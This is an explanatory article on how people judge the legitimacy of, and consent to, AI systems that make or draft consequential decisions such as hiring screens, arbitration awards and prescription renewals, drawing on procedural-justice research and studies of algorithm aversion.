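# Consent and perceived legitimacy when AI makes consequential decisions

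## What does it mean to accept an AI decision-maker?

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or prepare decisions that seriously affect people's lives, such as sorting job applications, drafting rulings in contract disputes and renewing prescriptions. Researchers who work on consent and perceived legitimacy study whether the people affected go along with such decisions, whether they believe the decision-maker has any right to decide about them, and whether they ever gave permission. Social psychologists have long studied these questions for courts and workplaces, political philosophers for the state, and medical ethicists for doctors. Researchers studying AI borrow from all three fields, and have come to use the word "acceptance" for several different things.

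A lawsuit in California shows how a person can take part in a decision process without accepting it as legitimate. In February 2023 Derek Mobley, an American job seeker, sued Workday, a company whose software employers use to receive and sort applications. According to HR Dive, a trade publication, Mobley said that he had applied since 2017 for over 100 positions at companies using Workday's tools, and that every one had turned him down. The rejections often came immediately or in the middle of the night, so he inferred that no person had read his applications. In one case, which the broadcaster KVIA reported from the court documents, he applied at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected by 1:50 a.m. Workday denies that its technology makes hiring decisions, and the litigation continues.

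Another applicant in a similar position might hold a simpler view, that software has no business judging her. It rejects her, and the next morning she applies again through the same system because every employer within reach uses it. An employer's figures would count her as a returning applicant. Her situation is plausible. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), which examined screening by the assessment company pymetrics, found that 4% of the people who applied to ten positions failed at all ten.

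### Acceptance, legitimacy and consent

Acceptance means going along with a decision or a decision-maker, for whatever reason. The applicant accepts the software in this sense, and so does somebody who admires it or has never noticed it. People can also work hard to comply with a system they resent. *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026) reports interviews with 17 job seekers, one of whom ran job advertisements through a word-cloud generator to find which words to use in a cover letter. This person called the process dystopian because a worker's worth depended on getting through "a series of automated gateways" that had nothing to do with the job.

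Perceived legitimacy is the belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide and that people ought to obey it. The applicant lacks this belief, and there is evidence of people like her. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, found respondents who doubted the legitimacy of AI hiring and still intended to apply. Some scholars define legitimacy itself as a matter of belief. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats it as "an audience-side phenomenon", which depends on whether those who live under a system recognise its authority as justified.

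Others think this leaves out the main question of normative legitimacy, which is whether a decision-maker has the right to decide, whatever people believe. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, complain that writers on automated decisions keep confusing normative legitimacy with public approval. The public regarded Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron as upstanding companies until their misconduct came out. Someone who calls police use of facial recognition illegitimate is making a claim about the practice, so a favourable opinion poll would not refute it.

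Making good decisions does not give a decision-maker the right to make them for others. In an example from Stone and Mittelstadt, you may be a far better investor than your spendthrift friend and care a great deal about your friend's welfare, but that doesn't entitle you to manage your friend's money. Fairness raises a similar difficulty, and *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) describes a further one, which is that a system can meet a statistical definition of fairness while the people it judges still think it unjust.

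The applicant could still be wrong. The law already lets companies choose whom to hire, and Stone and Mittelstadt assume that established powers like this one need no new justification. They ask for justification when automation brings in a new party, such as a software supplier, or changes an existing party's power. The employer may therefore be entitled to use the software, and the applicant's doubts, however sincere, would not settle whether it is.

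Consent is different again, because it is an act of giving permission. It is valid only if the person understands enough, is competent to decide and is free of controlling pressure. The applicant pressed a button marked "submit" and may have ticked a box, but whether that was valid consent depends largely on what alternatives she had. A person can also believe an institution is legitimate without consenting to it, as when a defendant regards a court as entirely legitimate but never agreed to appear before it.

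| Notion | The applicant's case | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Yes, she applies again | What people do: apply, comply, withdraw, sue |
| Perceived legitimacy | No, she thinks software has no right to judge her | What people say when someone asks about the right to decide |
| Normative legitimacy | Open | Moral and political argument, with public opinion as a rough guide at best |
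| Valid consent | Doubtful | What she knew, and what refusing would have cost her |

### The part the AI plays

What the applicant has to accept depends on how much of the decision the software makes. An AI that advises produces a score or a recommendation, and a person decides every case. An AI that screens reviews all the applications first, and a person decides among those that pass. An AI may also draft the whole decision for a person to amend and sign, or it may decide alone, so that its output takes effect without a person reviewing it.

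A "human in the loop" is a person who reviews an AI's output, or must approve it, before it takes effect. The phrase can obscure the fact that when an AI screens applicants before a human decides, the AI has in effect decided alone on those it rejects. Wang and colleagues gave job seekers a choice between "AI suggests, human decides" and "AI screens applicants first, human decides". Only the first arrangement lets a human see the applications that the AI would reject.

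Arbitration provides a clear example of drafting. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (2025) describes a service for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents, without live witnesses. The parties submit their claims and evidence and check the AI's summaries of them. The AI then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises where necessary and issues. The association's current product page, *AI Arbitrator*, adds that the parties never see the draft, so they cannot tell how much of the final award is the arbitrator's own. But they are in a very different position from the applicant, because both must opt in and otherwise they get an ordinary arbitration.

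An AI system can go from drafting decisions to making them alone while it is in use. Utah has allowed a chatbot from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a plan in which physicians review the output for the first 250 patients. Perrone (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, that doctors were still checking every order in July 2026 and that the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills. The exchange could look much the same to patients before and after that change.

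Sometimes the parties disagree about which role the AI has. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday, in a filing of 10 November, described itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argues that each customer switches on and configures the disputed features. Stone and Mittelstadt would count both Workday and the customer as decision-makers, because their definition includes anyone whose choices about the design, deployment or use of a system substantially affect the people it judges. This definition is a position in political philosophy and does not determine who is legally liable.

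### Who is doing the judging

People also judge an AI from different positions. Langer and Landers (2021), in *The future of artificial intelligence at work*, distinguish the decision-makers who use a system from the "second parties" it targets and the "third parties" who look on. The organisation that delegates a decision sees thousands of cases and saves time on each. The decision subject, the person the decision is about, usually sees only their own case. An onlooker neither saves time nor faces rejection. The same person can change positions, as when a manager who screens candidates with software applies for another job.

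The Utah programme has all three. State officials and the company set it up, and patients use it. The state's medical licensing board learned of it from the news, according to Perrone. Eleven board members wrote to the state in March asking for a halt, citing side effects and drug interactions. They may well be right about the risks, but their objection isn't evidence that patients reject the chatbot, and patient satisfaction wouldn't resolve the board's concerns.

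Whether someone is subject to a decision or only observing it matters even more for consent. An onlooker can have a well-informed view on whether an AI should decide other people's cases, but cannot give permission on their behalf simply by approving. Most respondents to a general public survey about AI in courts have no case before a court. Wang and colleagues recruited current job seekers and asked which system they themselves would prefer to be evaluated by, partly because earlier research had found that people subject to a decision react differently from observers.

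### How researchers study it

Most of the evidence comes from experiments. Researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a decision process, so a systematic difference in their responses comes from the process and not from differences between the people. The experiments vary in how real the decision is.

In a vignette experiment, people read a short description of a decision and rate it. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020), for example, compared how legitimate people found European Union decision-making by humans, by AI alone and by the two together. Researchers often report the gap between two versions of a description as an effect size, d, which is the difference between the average ratings divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual ratings around their average). A d of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart.

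Vignette studies cost little to run and measure perceived legitimacy about as directly as anything can. They cannot show consent, because readers face no real decision that they could permit, but they can help indirectly. If half the readers are told more about how the system works and approve of it less, the other half's approval rested partly on ignorance. Langer and Landers warn that the field relies so heavily on vignettes that its findings may not carry over to other settings.

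Some researchers simulate the decision instead. *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026) gave participants a simulated interview with an AI avatar for a customer support job, then sent everyone the same polite rejection with an invitation to apply again. The participants were reacting to a rejection they had just received, although the job wasn't real.

Wang and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features are set at random. They had 1,919 job seekers in the United States each make eight choices between two hiring systems. The systems varied in who decides and in the share of qualified applicants they wrongly reject (10%, 20% or 30%). They also varied in whether they offer an explanation, an independent audit for bias, an opt-out (a human evaluation from the outset) and an appeal (a second look by a human after a rejection). In one pairing, System A let the AI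 decide alone, gave no explanation and wrongly rejected about 10% of qualified applicants. System B had a human decide with a suggestion from the AI, gave a meaningful explanation and wrongly rejected 30%.

Because the features vary independently, the researcher can compare all the packages that include an appeal with all those that don't. Suppose that packages with an appeal are chosen in 55% of their comparisons and packages without one in 45%. The appeal then raises the probability that a package is chosen by ten percentage points, averaged over the other features.

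Such a figure is an average effect and doesn't show what share of people favor a feature. In a group of ten applicants, for example, six might slightly dislike a feature, so that it lowers their chance of choosing a package by 0.05, while the other four want it badly and it raises their chance by 0.60. The average effect is (6 × −0.05 + 4 × 0.60) / 10 = 0.21, which is large and positive even though most of the group would rather not have the feature.

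*AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), a conjoint experiment in which hiring professionals chose between candidates, points out that people use rating scales differently and that a forced choice avoids this problem. But a forced choice also makes consent harder to study, because a job seeker who would refuse both systems still has to pick one, and that pick looks like anyone else's. Wang and colleagues list the missing "reject both" option among their limitations. They also asked how acceptable each system was, so a respondent could choose System B and still mark both as completely unacceptable. The choices show the terms people would prefer if an AI were going to judge them anyway, but not whether they agree to be judged by one.

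Incentivised games test acceptance of an AI decision-maker with real money at stake. An experimenter might give online workers a few short quizzes, have either a human manager or an algorithm assign each of them to an easier or a harder task, and pay more for the harder one. If workers can give up part of their earnings to have the human decide, the amount they give up measures how much they mind the algorithm deciding. Consent is fairly easy to establish in such a game because the rules are short and a worker who dislikes them can leave at the cost of a few dollars. But the same simplicity and low stakes make a worker's consent to an algorithm settling a two-dollar bonus a poor guide to what that person would permit in a custody case.

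Field experiments give the best evidence of acceptance because the decisions are real. A company might randomly assign its applicants to an AI or a human interviewer and record who finishes, who withdraws and who takes the job. But real stakes also put pressure on applicants. If nearly everyone completes the AI interview, they could be content with it or have no alternative. Letting applicants choose their interviewer would help distinguish between these explanations, provided that the human option took no longer and carried the same chance of a job. Even then, the data would omit anyone who saw AI mentioned in the advertisement and never applied.

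## Why do people accept decisions that go against them?

People who lose a case or miss out on a job often accept the result if they think the decision-maker reached it fairly. Psychologists call this the fair process effect, and they still disagree about why it occurs. They established it in courts and workplaces where people made the decisions, long before anyone could test whether it applies to AI.

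In the 1980s, New Jersey found by accident how much litigants value being heard. To reduce a backlog of civil cases, the state began sending motor accident claims worth up to $15,000 to an arbitrator, whose award either side could reject in favour of a trial. Officials expected this to save time, but cases took longer to finish, as MacCoun (2005) recounts in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*. Few of the cases would have reached trial anyway, and many that would have been settled privately now went to a hearing. The share settled privately fell from 92% to 45%. In surveys, both plaintiffs and defendants rated the chance to tell their side of the story as more important than winning or keeping costs down. People can give survey answers that flatter themselves, but these litigants had also chosen hearings over private settlements.

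### Control over the process

Research on procedural justice, the fairness of how a decision is reached, began with a 1975 book of experiments by the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker. They distinguished process control, which is a disputing party's control over the evidence and arguments presented to the decision-maker, from decision control, which is control over the outcome.

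Common procedures divide process control and decision control differently. Two parties who bargain keep both. If they bring in a mediator, they give up some process control, but either can still refuse a settlement. In an adversarial court, the parties investigate and present the facts, and the judge decides. Thibaut and Walker called a procedure autocratic if an official gathers the evidence, hears from the parties when he chooses, and decides. A job applicant whose CV goes through screening software is in a similar position. She supplies the CV, but the employer and its software supplier choose what the software looks for. Parties who use the American Arbitration Association's AI service keep much more process control, since they can check how the AI summarises their evidence.

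In their 1977 review of the book, Diamond and Zeisel describe an experiment in which participants were accused of business espionage in a hypothetical case. The experimenters led some participants to believe they were guilty and others that they were innocent, and told the rest nothing about their guilt. They then tried each participant under an adversarial or an inquisitorial (autocratic) procedure and announced a verdict. Participants and observers both preferred the adversarial trial. In a second study, students in the United States, England, France and Germany also preferred it, although French and German courts work differently.

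A further experiment tested three features of the adversarial procedure separately: there are two lawyers instead of one, each lawyer is on their client's side, and clients choose their lawyers. Each feature raised participants' satisfaction by the same amount, but observers cared only about the presence of a second lawyer. This is an early sign that polling observers can miss things that matter to the people subject to a decision.

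Thibaut and Walker explained the preference by self-interest. Two parties with opposed interests will not agree on the correct answer, so each wants the best chance of influencing whoever decides. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, describes the 1978 version of their theory. Thibaut and Walker accepted that party control could make decisions less accurate. In one experiment, people in the role of advocates passed on almost none of the facts that hurt their client, whereas neutral investigators passed on helpful and harmful facts at about the same rate. Thibaut and Walker therefore recommended autocratic procedures for scientific questions, where everyone gains from finding the truth, and adversarial ones for legal disputes, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

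The experiments were weak evidence about which country has the better courts. Diamond and Zeisel pointed out that lawyers in continental Europe also propose evidence and question witnesses, so the laboratory version of the inquisitorial trial was at times a parody of the real one. They also doubted that college students could represent the public. At least one later study, cited by Sevier, found an exception among Dutch participants, who preferred the inquisitorial system. But the simpler finding, that people think a procedure is fairer when they can put their case, has held up in many countries and in settings well beyond the courtroom.

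### What makes a procedure fair

People often complain of unfairness for reasons other than a lack of control. In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six criteria by which people judge whether a procedure is fair. The table illustrates each with an imaginary benefits office that decides whether injured people are fit for work.

| Criterion | What it requires | A failure at the benefits office |
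|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Similar treatment across people and over time | Two claimants with the same injury and the same papers get opposite answers |
| Bias suppression | No favouritism or other outside influence | The assessor earns a bonus for every refusal |
| Accuracy | Decisions of objectively high quality | The office relies on a medical report that predates the injury |
| Correctability | A way to put right a wrong or unfair decision | Nobody will reopen the file when the claimant points out the old report |
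| Representation | A part in the process for the people it affects | The office never asks the claimant what she can and cannot do |
| Ethicality | Respect for general standards of fairness and morality | The assessor tricks the claimant into a damaging statement |

Representation is the only criterion that overlaps with Thibaut and Walker's theory. The criteria can also conflict. For example, a magistrate who fits each sentence to the individual offender may make better decisions, but they will be less consistent.

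Tyler (1988), in *What Is Procedural Justice?*, tested which criteria people use to judge whether authorities have acted fairly. He surveyed 1,575 residents of Chicago by telephone in 1984 and analysed the answers of 652 who had dealt with the police or the courts in the previous year. About half of these had called the police for help, and the police had stopped nearly a third. Seven criteria independently affected people's judgements: whether the authorities tried to be fair, were honest, behaved ethically, let people put their case, made good decisions, offered a way to correct errors and avoided bias.

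Tyler's seven criteria do not include consistency, although four earlier studies had found it to be the main one. One likely reason is that people need to compare cases to judge consistency, and a driver whom the police have stopped only once has little to compare that stop with. A rejected job applicant also usually knows only her own case, so being told that the employer's software treats everyone alike may impress her less than it impresses onlookers.

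Two of the seven, trying to be fair and being honest, concern an official's intentions. It is hard to say what it would mean for a scoring program to try to be fair. An applicant might instead consider the intentions of the employer who installed it, but she may know even less about those than about the program.

### What a procedure tells people about their standing

In 1988 the psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler offered a different explanation of why people care about procedure. People want to know whether the groups they belong to, such as a firm or a nation, respect them, and they infer this from how the group's authorities treat them. A judge who listens carefully to a litigant, rather than cutting her off, shows that her account of events deserves attention, even if the verdict would be the same either way. On this relational view, people value having a voice partly for its own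 sake.

The instrumental account can explain much of the same evidence. *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?* (Tyler and Sevier, 2014) describes this account as the view that people use a court's procedures to estimate whether it has found the truth and punished justly. A litigant may be glad that the judge listened only because she believes that judges who listen make fewer mistakes. To tell the two accounts apart, a researcher has to let people speak when nothing they say can improve the result.

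In 1977, Robert Folger introduced the word "voice" into the field with a study that separated the effect of having a say from the effect of getting more. He compared people who could express an opinion about an unequal division of rewards with people who could not, and separately varied whether the inequality stayed constant or shrank over time. But speaking up partway through a series of decisions might still affect the later ones, so people may have valued having a say as a way to get more.

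In 1990, Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested whether people value having a say even when it can't affect the decision. An experimenter set participants a performance goal for a task. Some participants could give their views before the goal was set, some only afterward, and the rest not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as fairest, followed by those who spoke afterward and then those who had no say. Participants' sense of control explained part of why having a say made the procedure seem fairer, but not all of it.

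This is the best evidence that voice has some value even when it comes too late to change anything. It is hard to explain by influence over the goal why speaking late was better than not speaking at all, because the goal was already fixed. The further gain from speaking early fits the instrumental account, but asking for someone's views before the decision is also more respectful than asking afterwards, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two motives. The goal also mattered little outside the laboratory, and a person facing eviction might get no comfort from a hearing after the event.

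Other studies favour the instrumental explanation. *Testing a Model of Voice, Control, Procedural Justice, and Organizational Commitment*, a survey of 157 production workers about budgeting, found that voice made procedures seem fairer by giving workers a sense of control. It did not confirm any separate benefit from self-expression. The balance may depend on whom people are addressing, since the two laboratory studies in *When Will Grievants Desire Voice?* (2000) found that people's wish to speak up varied with the characteristics of the authority hearing their complaint.

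Giving people a voice can also backfire. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reviews evidence that voice conveys respect only if people feel heard. It cites one study in which speaking up made a procedure seem less fair when people had little chance of influencing the result. An employer that invites rejected applicants to comment but never reads the comments may seem less fair than one that invites no comments, at least once applicants find out.

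### From fair treatment to compliance

Tyler used the relational idea to explain why people obey the law. In his account, fair treatment makes an authority seem more legitimate, and people who see an authority as legitimate comply even when a decision goes against them. If he is right, an authority that treats people fairly needs less force to make them comply.

For *The Role of Perceived Injustice in Defendants' Evaluations of Their Courtroom Experience*, Tyler interviewed defendants in traffic and misdemeanour courts. He found that the outcome of a case did not help explain their attitudes to judges and courts once he accounted for perceived fairness. Those defendants had fairly little to lose, but Casper, Tyler and Fisher (1988) studied people facing serious charges in *Procedural Justice in Felony Cases*. MacCoun reports that in this line of research even defendants with long prison sentences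 thought better of the authorities if they saw the process as fair. *Governing amid Diversity* extended the finding to a national political institution that most respondents had never dealt with personally.

Losing is still unpleasant after a fair hearing. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, note that people's satisfaction with a result depends more on whether the result seems fair than on the procedure, while their view of the institution depends more on the procedure. A rejected job applicant could therefore stay angry about the decision but think the employer was entitled to make it.

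To study why people accept decisions, researchers need to know what people do as well as what they say. Lind and three colleagues used records from federal courts in nine states, where litigants could accept an arbitrator's award or insist on a trial. Acceptance was more than twice as strongly associated with how fair litigants thought the procedure was (a standardised coefficient of 0.47) as with the size of the award (0.20). A standardised coefficient is the average number of standard deviations by which one measure changes when another rises by one standard deviation and the other factors in the model stay the same.

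Researchers dispute whether fair treatment causes people to accept decisions or to see the decision-maker as legitimate. Someone who already regards a court as legitimate may describe its hearing as fair for that reason, and a litigant who has decided to accept an award may remember the hearing more kindly. Questions about fairness and satisfaction also overlap in meaning, so the answers would agree to some extent whatever the cause. MacCoun accepts that field studies are more realistic but leave causes uncertain, and that even interviewing the same people repeatedly can mislead if the measurements are unreliable. He defends the causal claim on the grounds that laboratory experiments, in which the researcher sets the procedure, point the same way.

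Some experiments measure behaviour. In 1993 Jerald Greenberg had 102 students do clerical work and underpaid some of them. He varied whether the method for setting the pay was sound and how considerately the experimenter treated the students, then measured how much money they stole. The underpaid students stole most when the procedure was also unfair. Because the students were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that unfair procedures cause people to break rules. But students who took a few dollars may have been getting even with the experimenter, so the result tells us little about whether perceived legitimacy makes citizens obey the law.

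There is strong evidence that fair procedures make decisions seem fairer, and reasonably good evidence that they make people more willing to accept them. It is less certain that they do so by raising perceived legitimacy. That link is the hardest to test, because researchers can randomly assign people to a procedure but cannot assign them a belief. If an organisation that deploys AI improves its procedures, people could therefore accept more of its decisions without being any more convinced that the AI has a right to make them.

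### Why procedure matters most to those who lose

Brockner and Wiesenfeld reviewed results from 45 independent samples and found that fair procedure usually made the most difference when the outcome was bad. Suppose winners rate their willingness to accept a decision at 8 out of 10 after a fair procedure and 7 after an unfair one, while losers give ratings of 6 and 3. Fair procedure would then raise willingness by one point among winners and three among losers.

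The pattern appeared in very different settings. In a study of 106 authors who had submitted articles to the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, the quality of the editor's explanation mattered more to how fair the decision seemed when the journal had rejected the article than when it had invited a revision. In another study, 270 students completed a work sample while a researcher considered them for a real temporary job. For students who were turned down, an explanation of the selection method made more difference to whether they would apply for or recommend a similar job. The review also includes samples from Germany, Hong Kong and the Netherlands.

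Brockner and Wiesenfeld suggest that people look for reasons when news is bad or unexpected. Losers therefore have more cause than winners to ask how the decision was made and whether it could have gone differently, and an unfair procedure makes a better result easy to imagine. Another possible explanation is self-interest, since people can put up with a loss now if they expect the procedure to bring them better results later. That prospect would help an applicant who expects to apply to the same employer again, but not somebody whose single asylum claim has just failed.

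The main exception is measures of how people see themselves. Among 69 students who had received their midterm results, the usual pattern was reversed for self-esteem. A plausible reason is that students find it harder to blame a bad mark on a fair exam. If so, a highly accurate AI could make rejected applicants think better of the employer but worse of themselves.

Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review shows that the pattern is common, but it does not estimate an average effect because the studies measured things as different as theft and commitment to an employer. The review also lists several studies that found no interaction and a few that found the opposite one. Still, the pattern means that an organisation has most to gain from a fair procedure when it is giving people bad news, which is one reason critics worry that fair-looking procedures pacify people.

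This makes people who were rejected the most informative group to study. Researchers who survey a general sample about AI decisions, or people who don't yet know their result, may underestimate how much procedure will matter to those who lose. For instance, the Utah patients whose prescriptions are renewed by a chatbot might hardly think about the procedure until the chatbot refuses a renewal.

### Two predictions for AI

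The two accounts of voice lead to different predictions about AI. Suppose an employer replaces recruiters who wrongly reject 30% of qualified applicants with software that wrongly rejects 10%, and applicants know and believe both figures. If people value procedure as a means to a better outcome, the software should satisfy them, and they should want a hearing only if it would reduce the remaining errors. If they also value procedure for what it shows about their standing, accuracy should not be enough. An applicant could accept that the software is more accurate and still resent that the employer did not think her worth a person's time.

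*Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) explains that people may regard an algorithm as neutral and free of personal bias, or may feel that it treats them as data points. The same person can have both reactions, so a single fairness rating will not show which reaction explains it.

The instrumental prediction depends on how accurate people think a system is, so a poor system may satisfy applicants who think computers do not make mistakes, while an excellent one will not satisfy applicants who think it is careless. Chen and colleagues examined the human-AI fairness gap, which is how much less fair people rate the same procedure when an AI conducts it. They found that beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the gap than beliefs about voice did. This favours the instrumental account, although their analysis was exploratory.

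The accounts may also be right about different decisions. In experiments, Sevier found that people see some legal cases as mainly about finding the truth, such as a murder where the killer's identity is disputed, and others as mainly about justice, such as those that depend on whether someone behaved reasonably. People were readier to regard a tribunal as legitimate when its procedure suited the purpose of the dispute. On this view, an accurate machine might satisfy people when the question is whether a payment arrived on time, but not when it is whether a late payer deserves another chance.

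The two accounts' predictions differ most over safeguards that change few results. If an AI hardly ever makes a mistake, a right of appeal to a human has little instrumental value because there is almost nothing for the human to correct. The appeal could still show applicants that the employer will listen to them. If the AI often errs, an appeal is useful on both accounts, so finding that people want one would not show which account is right. A better test is whether people stop wanting an appeal as errors become rare. Wang and colleagues' experiment with job seekers makes this test possible.

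## Do people distrust algorithms as such?

Most of the evidence suggests that people don't object to algorithms simply for being algorithms. If they did, greater accuracy or a fairer procedure would do little to win them over. People's preferences depend heavily on the task and on how good they think the algorithm is, and on average they prefer humans only slightly. But many of these findings come from experiments in which people use an algorithm's advice or choose it to work for them, which is different from having it decide about them.

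### Early experiments

Researchers have known since the 1950s that simple formulas often predict better than experts. The psychologist Paul Meehl found this in a 1954 review of 20 forecasting studies, on subjects such as academic performance and parole violations. Many professionals still trusted their own judgement. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave that name to the preference for a human over an algorithm that does as well or better, and tested one possible cause.

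In the first of the five studies, 361 participants predicted how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. Some participants first watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw how far off each one was. A second group made 15 forecasts of their own, a third did so and compared theirs with the model's, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their pay for forecasting ten more students' performance would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

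The model was more accurate than the participants, and relying on it would have earned them $1.78 on average instead of $1.38. But participants who had watched it perform were less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were still among the least likely to bet on it.

Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Some of that loss may have been reasonable, because the model's forecasts were off by about 23 percentiles on average, and participants who knew only that "thoughtful analysts" had built it may have expected much better. But high expectations can't explain why participants preferred a human forecaster with even larger errors.

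A little control makes people much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict high school students' results on a maths test and told them that a model's forecasts missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. 32% of participants chose the model's forecasts over their own when they couldn't change them, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In a second study, 47% chose the model when they couldn't adjust its forecasts, 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 or up to 5 percentiles, and 68% when the limit was 2.

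People seem to want some control but not to care much about how much they get. Participants in a supplementary study also preferred another person's forecasts when they could modify them, so the preference isn't specific to algorithms. This is troubling for consent, because an organisation could gain a lot of acceptance by offering control that changes almost nothing.

Later writers often cited the 2015 paper as proof that people distrust algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that participants who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose a human. In their own first experiment, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice and then revised their guess. The advice was always 163 pounds, but some participants read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from earlier participants.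 The researchers then measured how far people moved towards it:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

The average score was 0.45 when people thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would score 0.45 (9/20) by moving to 152, and 0.30 by moving only to 149.

This preference for an algorithm's judgement, called algorithm appreciation, also appeared in forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction. It weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, so some apparent aversion to algorithms may be overconfidence in oneself. Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because Dietvorst and colleagues found that people also lost interest in the model when the alternative was another participant's forecasts.

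People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on the task. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) describes an experiment that advertised advice from either an algorithm or a human. For financial advice, 1.6% of people clicked on the algorithm's advertisement and 1.8% on the human's. For dating advice, the figures were 0.5% and 2.1%. In another experiment, participants predicted a stock index. Those who had read that feelings drive share prices relied on an algorithm about half as much as those who had read that numerical indicators do. Reliance on an algorithm therefore depends partly on how the task is described. People tend to see hiring as subjective and to think that humans do it better.

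These early results mostly involve simple statistical models. The algorithm in Logg and colleagues' first experiment just averaged other people's guesses.

### Capability and personal treatment

Because many findings conflicted, researchers began combining studies in meta-analyses. In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and don't think the task calls for personal treatment.

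MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives examples. Forecasting a product's sales meets both conditions. AI can diagnose skin cancer as well as doctors can, but patients want someone to consider their particular case. Consumer researchers call the worry that AI won't do this "uniqueness neglect". Running an experiment with human participants needs little personal treatment, but AI has not been shown to do it well. Coders rated every task on both conditions, so the ratings may not match what each study's participants thought.

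Where both conditions held, people preferred AI (d = 0.27, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). Otherwise they preferred humans (d = −0.50, 95% confidence interval −0.63 to −0.37). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the human 58% of the time when both conditions held and 36% of the time when they didn't, so the differences are real but the ratings overlap a lot. These percentages are Φ(d/√2), where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value.

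Qin and colleagues also report results for each combination of conditions. The table leaves out eight outliers, so its averages differ slightly from the pooled figures.

| Do people think AI is more capable? | Do they think the task needs personal treatment? | Average d | 95% confidence interval | 80% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | 0.17 to 0.37 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.54 to −0.32 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
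| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.47 to −0.25 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −0.64 to −0.31 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

Failing one condition has about the same effect as failing both. So an employer who convinces applicants that its software outperforms recruiters may gain nothing if the applicants still think a job application deserves individual attention.

The confidence intervals show how precisely the researchers know each average. The prediction intervals are more useful for predicting a new case, because about four out of five new studies should fall within them. Even for tasks that meet both conditions, the prediction interval includes some preference for humans, so the framework is a poor guide to any single application.

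Qin and colleagues also sorted tasks by how much logical reasoning or emotion they involve, a distinction close to Castelo and colleagues'. No combination that used these ratings identified tasks on which people significantly preferred AI. On emotional tasks where people thought AI was more capable, the average leaned slightly towards AI (d = 0.18), but the interval included zero. This suggests that people object to AI less because a task is emotional than because they think the AI is bad at it or will overlook their circumstances.

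The preference for AI was stronger for physical robots than for software, in attitudes than in behaviour, and in countries with low unemployment. It was also stronger when studies showed each participant only one kind of decision-maker rather than both. The preference for humans was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use. Such countries differ from others in many ways, so this doesn't show that education makes a person warier of AI. The difference between attitudes and behaviour is a greater concern for research on acceptance, because people may be less willing to hand a decision to AI than their survey answers suggest.

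*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) analysed 287 effect sizes from 119,358 people and found a slight overall preference for humans (d = −0.15, from −0.22 to −0.08). Individual effects ranged from −2.04 to 1.53, so the average describes few actual situations. After adjusting for other differences between the studies, acceptance of AI was 0.48 standard deviations higher when people saw it as more capable than humans, and 0.34 lower when it acted with little or no human intervention than when it gave advice. Acceptance was also lower for tasks that involved moral judgement or sensitive personal data, and many consequential decisions involve both.

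### Control or better results

People who turn down an algorithm may dislike giving up control, and might dislike giving it to a human expert just as much. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, tested this in three experiments with about 210 participants each. In the first, participants imagined investing part of their income and rated whether they would choose a human expert or an algorithm, from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). Each option offered an expected return of either 3% or 21%, and either gave the participant the final say or invested the money automatically.

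The returns on offer explained about 46% of the variation in answers, while control explained only about 3%. The average answer was 3.75, which did not differ significantly from the midpoint of 4. In the second experiment, participants had a real £1 to invest. Returns mattered as much as before and control made no detectable difference, although a few pence may be too little for anyone to care about having the final say.

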